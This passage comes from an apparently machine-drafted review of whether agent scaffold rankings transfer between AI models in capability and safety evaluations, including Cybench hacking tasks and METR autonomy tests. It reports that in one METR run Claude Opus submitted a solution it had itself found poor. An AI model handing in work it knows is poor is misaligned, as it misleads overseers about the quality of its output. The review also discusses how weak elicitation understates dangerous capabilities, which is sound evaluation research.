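Selective reporting is harder to check, because readers see only the models that researchers chose to include. Researchers also rarely repeat their searches. Park and colleagues ran most of theirs once, and repeated three to see how much the results varied. On one group of test tasks, the two AutoSaddler searches scored 60.7 and 58.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 for the default. Two runs of GEPA, the prompt optimiser, scored 47.9 and 50.6. If each scaffold comes from a single search, a difference of two or three points between them may therefore be luck.

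### Seven scaffolds on Opus and Haiku

Park and colleagues ran the same scaffolds with Opus and Haiku, so the rankings can also be compared directly. Besides the default, GEPA and AutoSaddler, they tested Meta-Harness, a search in which a coding agent edits the scaffold more freely, and three reduced versions of AutoSaddler. All the searches used Opus. The scores are averages of three test runs on 300 tasks.

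| Scaffold | Opus score | Haiku score | Opus rank | Haiku rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | 62.0 | 35.6 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoSaddler, shallow diagnosis of failures | 57.8 | 29.2 | 2 | 6 |
| AutoSaddler, unrestricted edits | 56.9 | 32.0 | 3 | 2 |
| GEPA | 54.6 | 31.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2 | 30.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Default | 53.0 | 30.0 | 6 | 5 |
| AutoSaddler, no development tasks or record | 50.6 | 26.9 | 7 | 7 |

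AutoSaddler came first on both models. GEPA, Meta-Harness and the default also kept the same order, and all four would rank identically by chance once in 24 times. But the order of those three is less certain, because they are within 1.6 points of one another on each model, less than the difference between two GEPA searches.

The Spearman correlation between the seven scaffolds' rankings on Opus and Haiku is 0.64. This comes entirely from the best and worst scaffolds, since the correlation among the middle five is zero. The version with shallow diagnosis causes most of the disagreement, ranking second on Opus and sixth on Haiku. Its scores varied by more than three points between test runs on each model, so noise may explain part of the difference.

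An evaluator who chose among the seven by testing on Haiku would have picked AutoSaddler, and the regret on Opus would have been zero. Without AutoSaddler on the list, the evaluator would have picked the version with unrestricted edits, and the regret on Opus would have been 0.9 points. Testing on Opus to choose for Haiku would have been riskier, because the version with shallow diagnosis, which ranked second on Opus, scored slightly below the default on Haiku.

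Qian and colleagues studied a related choice, which model should write the scaffold. GPT-5.5 wrote the best scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and the second best for Gemini, where Claude Opus 4.7's were 2.2 points better. The two rankings of the five writers have a correlation of 0.8. However, the writers' average scores on GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 56 to 86 per cent, which makes them much easier to rank than scaffolds of similar quality.

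### The cost of borrowing a scaffold

*MoHA* (Chao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to make a separate scaffold for each of three models, then ran every scaffold with every model. The agents answer questions about long videos. The model under test plans where to look, and a second model analyses the chosen clips. The search can add an overview of the video, a memory, a check of the answer, a text reader or a speech recogniser, and it keeps an addition only if it helps on validation questions. It also adjusts the number and size of the frames given to the second model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

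| Scaffold | Score with GPT-5.5 planning | Score with Qwen3.5-27B planning | Score with Qwen3.5-9B planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 66.2 | 53.9 | 22.8 |
| Adapted to GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 50.4 | 41.9 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | 65.2 | 35.5 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-9B | 67.7 | 57.0 | 51.1 |

Every model did best with the scaffold found by searching on that model. Scaffolds found on other models beat the starting scaffold in five of six cases. Across all six, they averaged 6.4 points above the starting scaffold and 10.5 points below the model's own. In the three moves from a smaller model to a larger one, the transferred scaffolds scored 5.4, 3.1 and 1.5 points above the starting scaffold, and 5.7, 8.2 and 9.6 points below the larger model's own. On average, the larger models got less than a third of the improvement that their own scaffolds gave them.

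Changing the model that watches the clips gave a similar result. A scaffold adapted to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni raised the score with the larger Qwen3-Omni by 1.1 points, while one adapted to Qwen3-Omni raised it by 11.1.

These losses are much larger than those in Oved and colleagues' prompt searches, where prompts found on a cheap model did about as well as prompts found on the target model. The video study may overstate the usual loss, because it measured transfer only on long videos. Chao and colleagues made one shared scaffold by pooling results from all three models. With GPT-5.5, the shared scaffold scored 5.2 points below the model's own scaffold on long videos, but only 0.7 points below it on videos of all lengths. With Qwen3.5-27B, the shared scaffold was still 8 points behind on videos of all lengths.

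Some additions helped one model and hurt another. During the search, adding a check of the answer raised validation accuracy by 3.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B but lowered it by 21.9 for GPT-5.5 and 26.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The validation set had only 32 questions, so the 3.1-point gain amounts to one question, but the two drops are too large to dismiss. The overview helped both Qwen models and hurt GPT-5.5. The search added components one at a time, so these effects also depend on what each scaffold already contained.

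On the test questions, the effect of turning on every scaffold component also depended on the model. On long videos, the full scaffold scored 9.5 points higher than the starting scaffold with GPT-5.5 and 21.5 points higher with Qwen3.5-9B, but 16.3 points lower with Qwen3.5-27B. The smallest model would have been the better proxy for GPT-5.5, since an evaluator who tested only on Qwen3.5-27B would have rejected a scaffold that helped GPT-5.5. The comparison is slightly uneven because Chao and colleagues tuned the video settings separately for each model.

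They also tried choosing the additions for Qwen3.5-9B at random, still testing each one on that model before keeping it. Three such searches reached 44.1, 45.6 and 46.1 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent when the failures were diagnosed first. All three random searches still beat the scaffolds found by careful searches on the two larger models, which scored 41.9 and 35.5 per cent when moved to Qwen3.5-9B.

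## Evidence and practice in dangerous-capability and safety evaluation

An evaluator who borrows the wrong scaffold for a dangerous-capability test underestimates the model's abilities and reports that it is safer than it is. To avoid this, the AI Security Institute wants evaluations to test models at the upper limit of their abilities.

A scaffold chosen by proxy can therefore beat the default and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 35 per cent with the default scaffold, 45 per cent with the one chosen by proxy and 55 per cent with the best one available. An evaluator using the chosen scaffold would wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the best scaffold had scored 48 per cent, the regret would have been 3 points instead of 10 and the decision would have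 been right. The acceptable regret depends on how close the score is to the threshold.

### How much a plain scaffold can miss

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models with one simple scaffold, which offered a command line, a Python shell and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with it, well short of the 62.2 per cent solved by the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

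The 29-point gap reflects more than the scaffold's structure. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the leading scaffolds usually also use more computation per task and include prompts written for the specific benchmark. Evaluators testing general ability might reasonably exclude such prompts, but a malicious user with one target would tailor prompts to it.

They also forecast scores for January 2026 with little elicitation and with the best available. The forecasts were 54 and 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but 55 and 66 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had tried to get good results on it. A small gap between a plain scaffold and the best known one can therefore mean that little effort has gone into finding a better one.

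This study shows how much poor elicitation lowers scores, but not whether scaffold rankings carry over from one model to another. The simple scaffold was the same for every model, while the leaderboard scaffolds nearly always differed from one result to the next, so no set of scaffolds can be ranked on two models.

### When the proxy fails every task

A small model may be unable to do any of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test. Suppose an evaluator tests a small model with six scaffolds, on 40 hard tasks each, and it solves none. If a scaffold's true success rate is p, the chance of failing 40 independent tasks is (1 − p)⁴⁰. That chance is 45 per cent at a true rate of 2 per cent, and still about 4 per cent at a true rate of 7.5 per cent. When there are no successes, a common shortcut puts the upper end of the 95 per cent range for p at 3 divided by the number of tasks, which here is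 3/40, or 7.5 per cent.

So each scaffold's true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7.5 per cent. Two scaffolds with true rates of 0.5 and 5 per cent would both score zero about one time in ten. With only the proxy results, the evaluator would have to choose among the scaffolds at random, even though they might differ by 30 or 40 points on the target.

More runs can help if the true success rates are above zero. Reliably telling a 1 per cent rate from a 5 per cent rate takes about 280 independent runs with each scaffold, which is affordable on a cheap model. But few evaluators have 280 suitable tasks. Repeating the same 40 tasks helps only if the small model sometimes succeeds by luck. If it lacks a skill that every task requires, it will keep scoring zero.

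A model can also score zero because it refuses a task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, and only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused any tasks on ethical grounds. An evaluator who counts a proxy model's refusals as failures may reject a scaffold that would work well with a target model that doesn't refuse. Evaluators can catch this by reading a sample of the failed runs.

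### Partial credit, easier tasks and stronger proxies

Cybench includes two possible remedies for the floor. Its 40 tasks come from professional hacking competitions, in which teams look for a weakness in a computer system and use it to obtain a secret string. Zhang and colleagues divided each task into steps and wrote a question for each step. The first question in one task is which file contains the account credentials, and the answer to the last question in every task is the secret string.

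These questions allow partial credit, which is the share of steps the model gets right. They also create an easier version of the task, because a model that answers them in turn gets hints about how to solve it. Without hints, the eight models solved between two and seven of the 40 tasks, while their partial credit ranged from 8.2 to 46.8 per cent. Llama 3 70B, the weakest, solved only two tasks, so it would have been a nearly useless proxy if full solutions were the only measure.

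Partial credit is useful for choosing a scaffold only if the scaffold that gets a model through the most steps also helps it finish the task most often. Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on their two top-performing models, which allows a small check of this. With "structured bash", the model writes a reflection, a plan and a log before each command. With "action-only", the model writes only the command. Of the other two, one adds an interactive terminal and the other adds web search. The table gives percentages based on the best of three attempts.

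| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: solved | Solved with hints | Partial credit | GPT-4o: solved | Solved with hints | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5 | 17.5 | 51.1 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 40.1 |
| Action-only | 15.0 | 17.5 | 49.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 44.4 |
| Interactive terminal | 20.0 | 27.5 | 49.1 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Web search | 20.0 | 20.0 | 49.9 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 42.1 |

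For both models, the scaffold with the highest partial credit did not solve the most tasks. With Claude, structured bash scored highest on partial credit, but two other scaffolds each solved one more task. With GPT-4o, action-only scored highest but solved two fewer tasks than structured bash. The interactive terminal scored lowest on partial credit with Claude, yet it tied for the most tasks solved and was clearly ahead when the model had hints.

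The version with hints did better. On each model, the scaffold that solved the most tasks with hints also solved the most without them, or tied for the most. The differences are only a few tasks, so they're weak evidence that hints are the better remedy in general. Hints also supply part of the plan, so a scaffold that mainly improves planning may look less useful than it would on the real task. And hints don't always make a task easier. In a separate test with one attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks without hints and six with them.

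An evaluator can also use tasks that are easier to begin with. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. The models solved many of the tasks that took people up to 11 minutes but, without hints, none that took longer. The hardest task took people 24 hours and 54 minutes. An evaluator who chooses a scaffold on the short tasks assumes that it will also be best on the long ones, where a model has far more chances to lose track of its work or follow a bad plan. In Starace's GAIA results, the choice of scaffold hardly changed Claude Opus's score on the easier questions but changed it by 28 points on the harder ones.

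A mid-strength proxy, such as last year's frontier model, can solve some of the tasks, so it avoids the floor without changing the tasks or the scoring. Using one assumes that what helps a model solve a fifth of the tasks also helps one that solves most of them. The saving is also much smaller, and it disappears if the proxy uses as much text as Sonnet did on GAIA.

All three remedies are safer for making a shortlist than for the final choice.

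### Scaffold rankings on hacking and autonomy tasks

Cybench also compares four scaffolds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the two rankings have little in common. The Spearman correlation between them, by tasks solved, is −0.21. Web search and the interactive terminal tied for best on Claude. An evaluator who chose between them on that basis would have scored 2.5 or 7.5 points below the best scaffold on GPT-4o, depending on which one they picked. An evaluator who chose by testing on GPT-4o would have scored 2.5 points below the best scaffold on Claude.

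These differences amount to only a few tasks. A regret of 7.5 points is three tasks out of 40, and the largest gap between scaffolds on Claude is two tasks. Extra attempts mattered about as much as the scaffold. With structured bash, GPT-4o solved five tasks in one attempt and seven when the best of three attempts counted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model, and suggest that extra tools allow more kinds of action but also make the work more complicated. Their results fit that explanation, but chance could also have produced most of the differences.

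Newer evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine-learning research, and METR uses the results to judge risks such as AI greatly speeding up AI research.

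METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which AI companies had built for their own models. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, the model first advises itself on strategy, then proposes several actions, rates them, and takes the top-rated one. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then tested Opus with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

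METR found no statistically significant difference between either company's scaffold and the one it was compared with. Across many random samples drawn from METR's results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, a result that leans towards Triframe.

METR checked whether technical problems had held the companies' scaffolds back. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. It also gave Opus with Claude Code four times as much text to work with, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon. A more likely explanation is that people mostly use these scaffolds interactively. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run with Claude Code, Opus found at the last step of its plan that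 its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

In preliminary measurements that METR reports in a footnote, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while the reverse was true for GPT-5. This is the result most relevant to choosing by proxy. If it holds up, choosing between METR's scaffolds by testing either model would have made the other look weaker. But METR doesn't report the size of the difference, and with only two scaffolds, two unrelated rankings would disagree half the time.

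Neither study properly tests whether scaffold rankings carry over from one model to another on dangerous-capability tasks. Both compare leading models from different companies, using at most four scaffolds, and neither pairs a cheap proxy model with a more expensive target model. Such a study may exist, but none of the work described so far does this. An evaluator who tunes a scaffold for hacking tasks on a small model is therefore relying on evidence from other kinds of task.

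### Safety scores from six models

Researchers have much more data on how models behave than on what harm they could do. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. Three of the study's four benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion). The fourth tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

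Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In the second, the model criticised its first answer and could revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses across all benchmarks, except that Gemini's figures exclude sycophancy.

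| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.4 |

This is a full grid, so it shows how the configurations rank on each of the six models. Each of the four configurations came first on at least one model. The agreement among the six rankings, converted to an average Spearman correlation as with Cao and colleagues' paraphrases, is 0.04. Without Gemini it is 0.32, mainly because map-reduce came last on four of the other five models.

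Map-reduce was Gemini's best configuration by less than a point. A developer who chose it for that reason would have lost 15.5 points of measured safety with Opus and 16.1 with DeepSeek, compared with using each model's own best configuration. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

A safety evaluator may instead want the configuration in which a model behaves worst, which is more consistent across models. Map-reduce gave the lowest score on four of the six. An evaluator who found that map-reduce was worst on Opus and then tested Gemini only with map-reduce would have missed a score 3.1 points lower with ReAct. But some of Gemini's drop with ReAct came from answers that the scoring program could not read, so the real difference is probably smaller.

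Much of the harm from map-reduce came from the way it changed the questions. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, which recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama.

Starace summarises the study as finding that scaffolds have little effect when the answer format stays the same, which is true of a smaller experiment with a different scaffold. Five models each answered 220 questions directly and through a scaffold in which three separate calls received the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. In multiple-choice form, each method gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. In open-ended form, the direct method gave 843 and the scaffold 837. Asking the same question three times changes the task very little, so this result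 may not apply to scaffolds that divide the work, add tools or run for hours. Gains on one model can also offset losses on another, leaving the totals equal.

A further experiment varied only the instructions. The same six models answered 300 questions from the bias benchmark with a review step that ranged from a plain pass-through to an aggressive search for bias. The average Spearman correlation between models, calculated from the published scores, is 0.56. The aggressive version lowered accuracy on every model, from 2.3 points on Opus to 22 points on Mistral. With that version, models tended to answer that the question could not be settled, even when the passage contained the answer. The best version still differed between models. Gemini did best with a moderate review, which on Mistral scored 10.6 points below that model's best version.

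These benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave, and several of the scaffolds' effects came from the format of the questions. A hacking task that asks the model to find a secret string has no answer options, so a scaffold can't drop them. Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities and leaves open whether they would be equally sensitive to scaffolding. The study is more useful as evidence that averaging over models can hide large interactions between model and scaffold than as a guide to which scaffold to use.

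### How evaluators tune their scaffolds

Evaluators often tune a scaffold on one or two models and then reuse it. For its original time-horizon measurements, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran the other models on the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the usual scaffold as a general one that METR modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview. METR also developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview but now considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

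This is a kind of choosing by proxy, but the proxies were among the strongest models of their day. It avoids floor effects and saves little money on the tuning itself, but the evaluator doesn't have to repeat weeks of work for each new model. METR treats its results as a reasonable lower bound on capability and accepts that some models may be more capable than they appeared. If a scaffold suits the models it was built around better than later ones, it could also make progress between them look slower than it was.

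Evaluators can instead tune the prompt and scaffold for each model, but then the comparison depends on whether each model received equal effort. A company has an advantage in tuning its own model because it knows which tools and formats the model saw in training. METR based its conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation, and partly on its own tests and the model's reasoning. An outside evaluator who has to rely on such statements can't easily tell how much a better scaffold would have improved the results.

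In its *Model guidance*, OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family to tune for, even if they are moving from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job and removing most step-by-step instructions. OpenAI says earlier models needed more help to stay on track, but the same instructions can narrow GPT-5.5's choices or make its answers mechanical.

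The guidance fits Khan's finding that a prompt full of rules helped older models but not a newer one. However, it is weak evidence about rank transfer. It gives no scores for old and new prompts on either model, so a reader cannot tell how often the old prompt loses or by how much. It is also general advice for many products, and a company has good reason to recommend new tuning even if only a minority of customers would benefit. Finally, the advice could be right even if the old prompt's gain transferred, because an old prompt could beat a bare request on GPT-5.5 and still be worse than a new one.

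OpenAI could provide evidence on the advice by scoring the old and new prompts on both the old and new models for each task. Developers who follow its recommendation to test on representative examples will already have two of these four scores.
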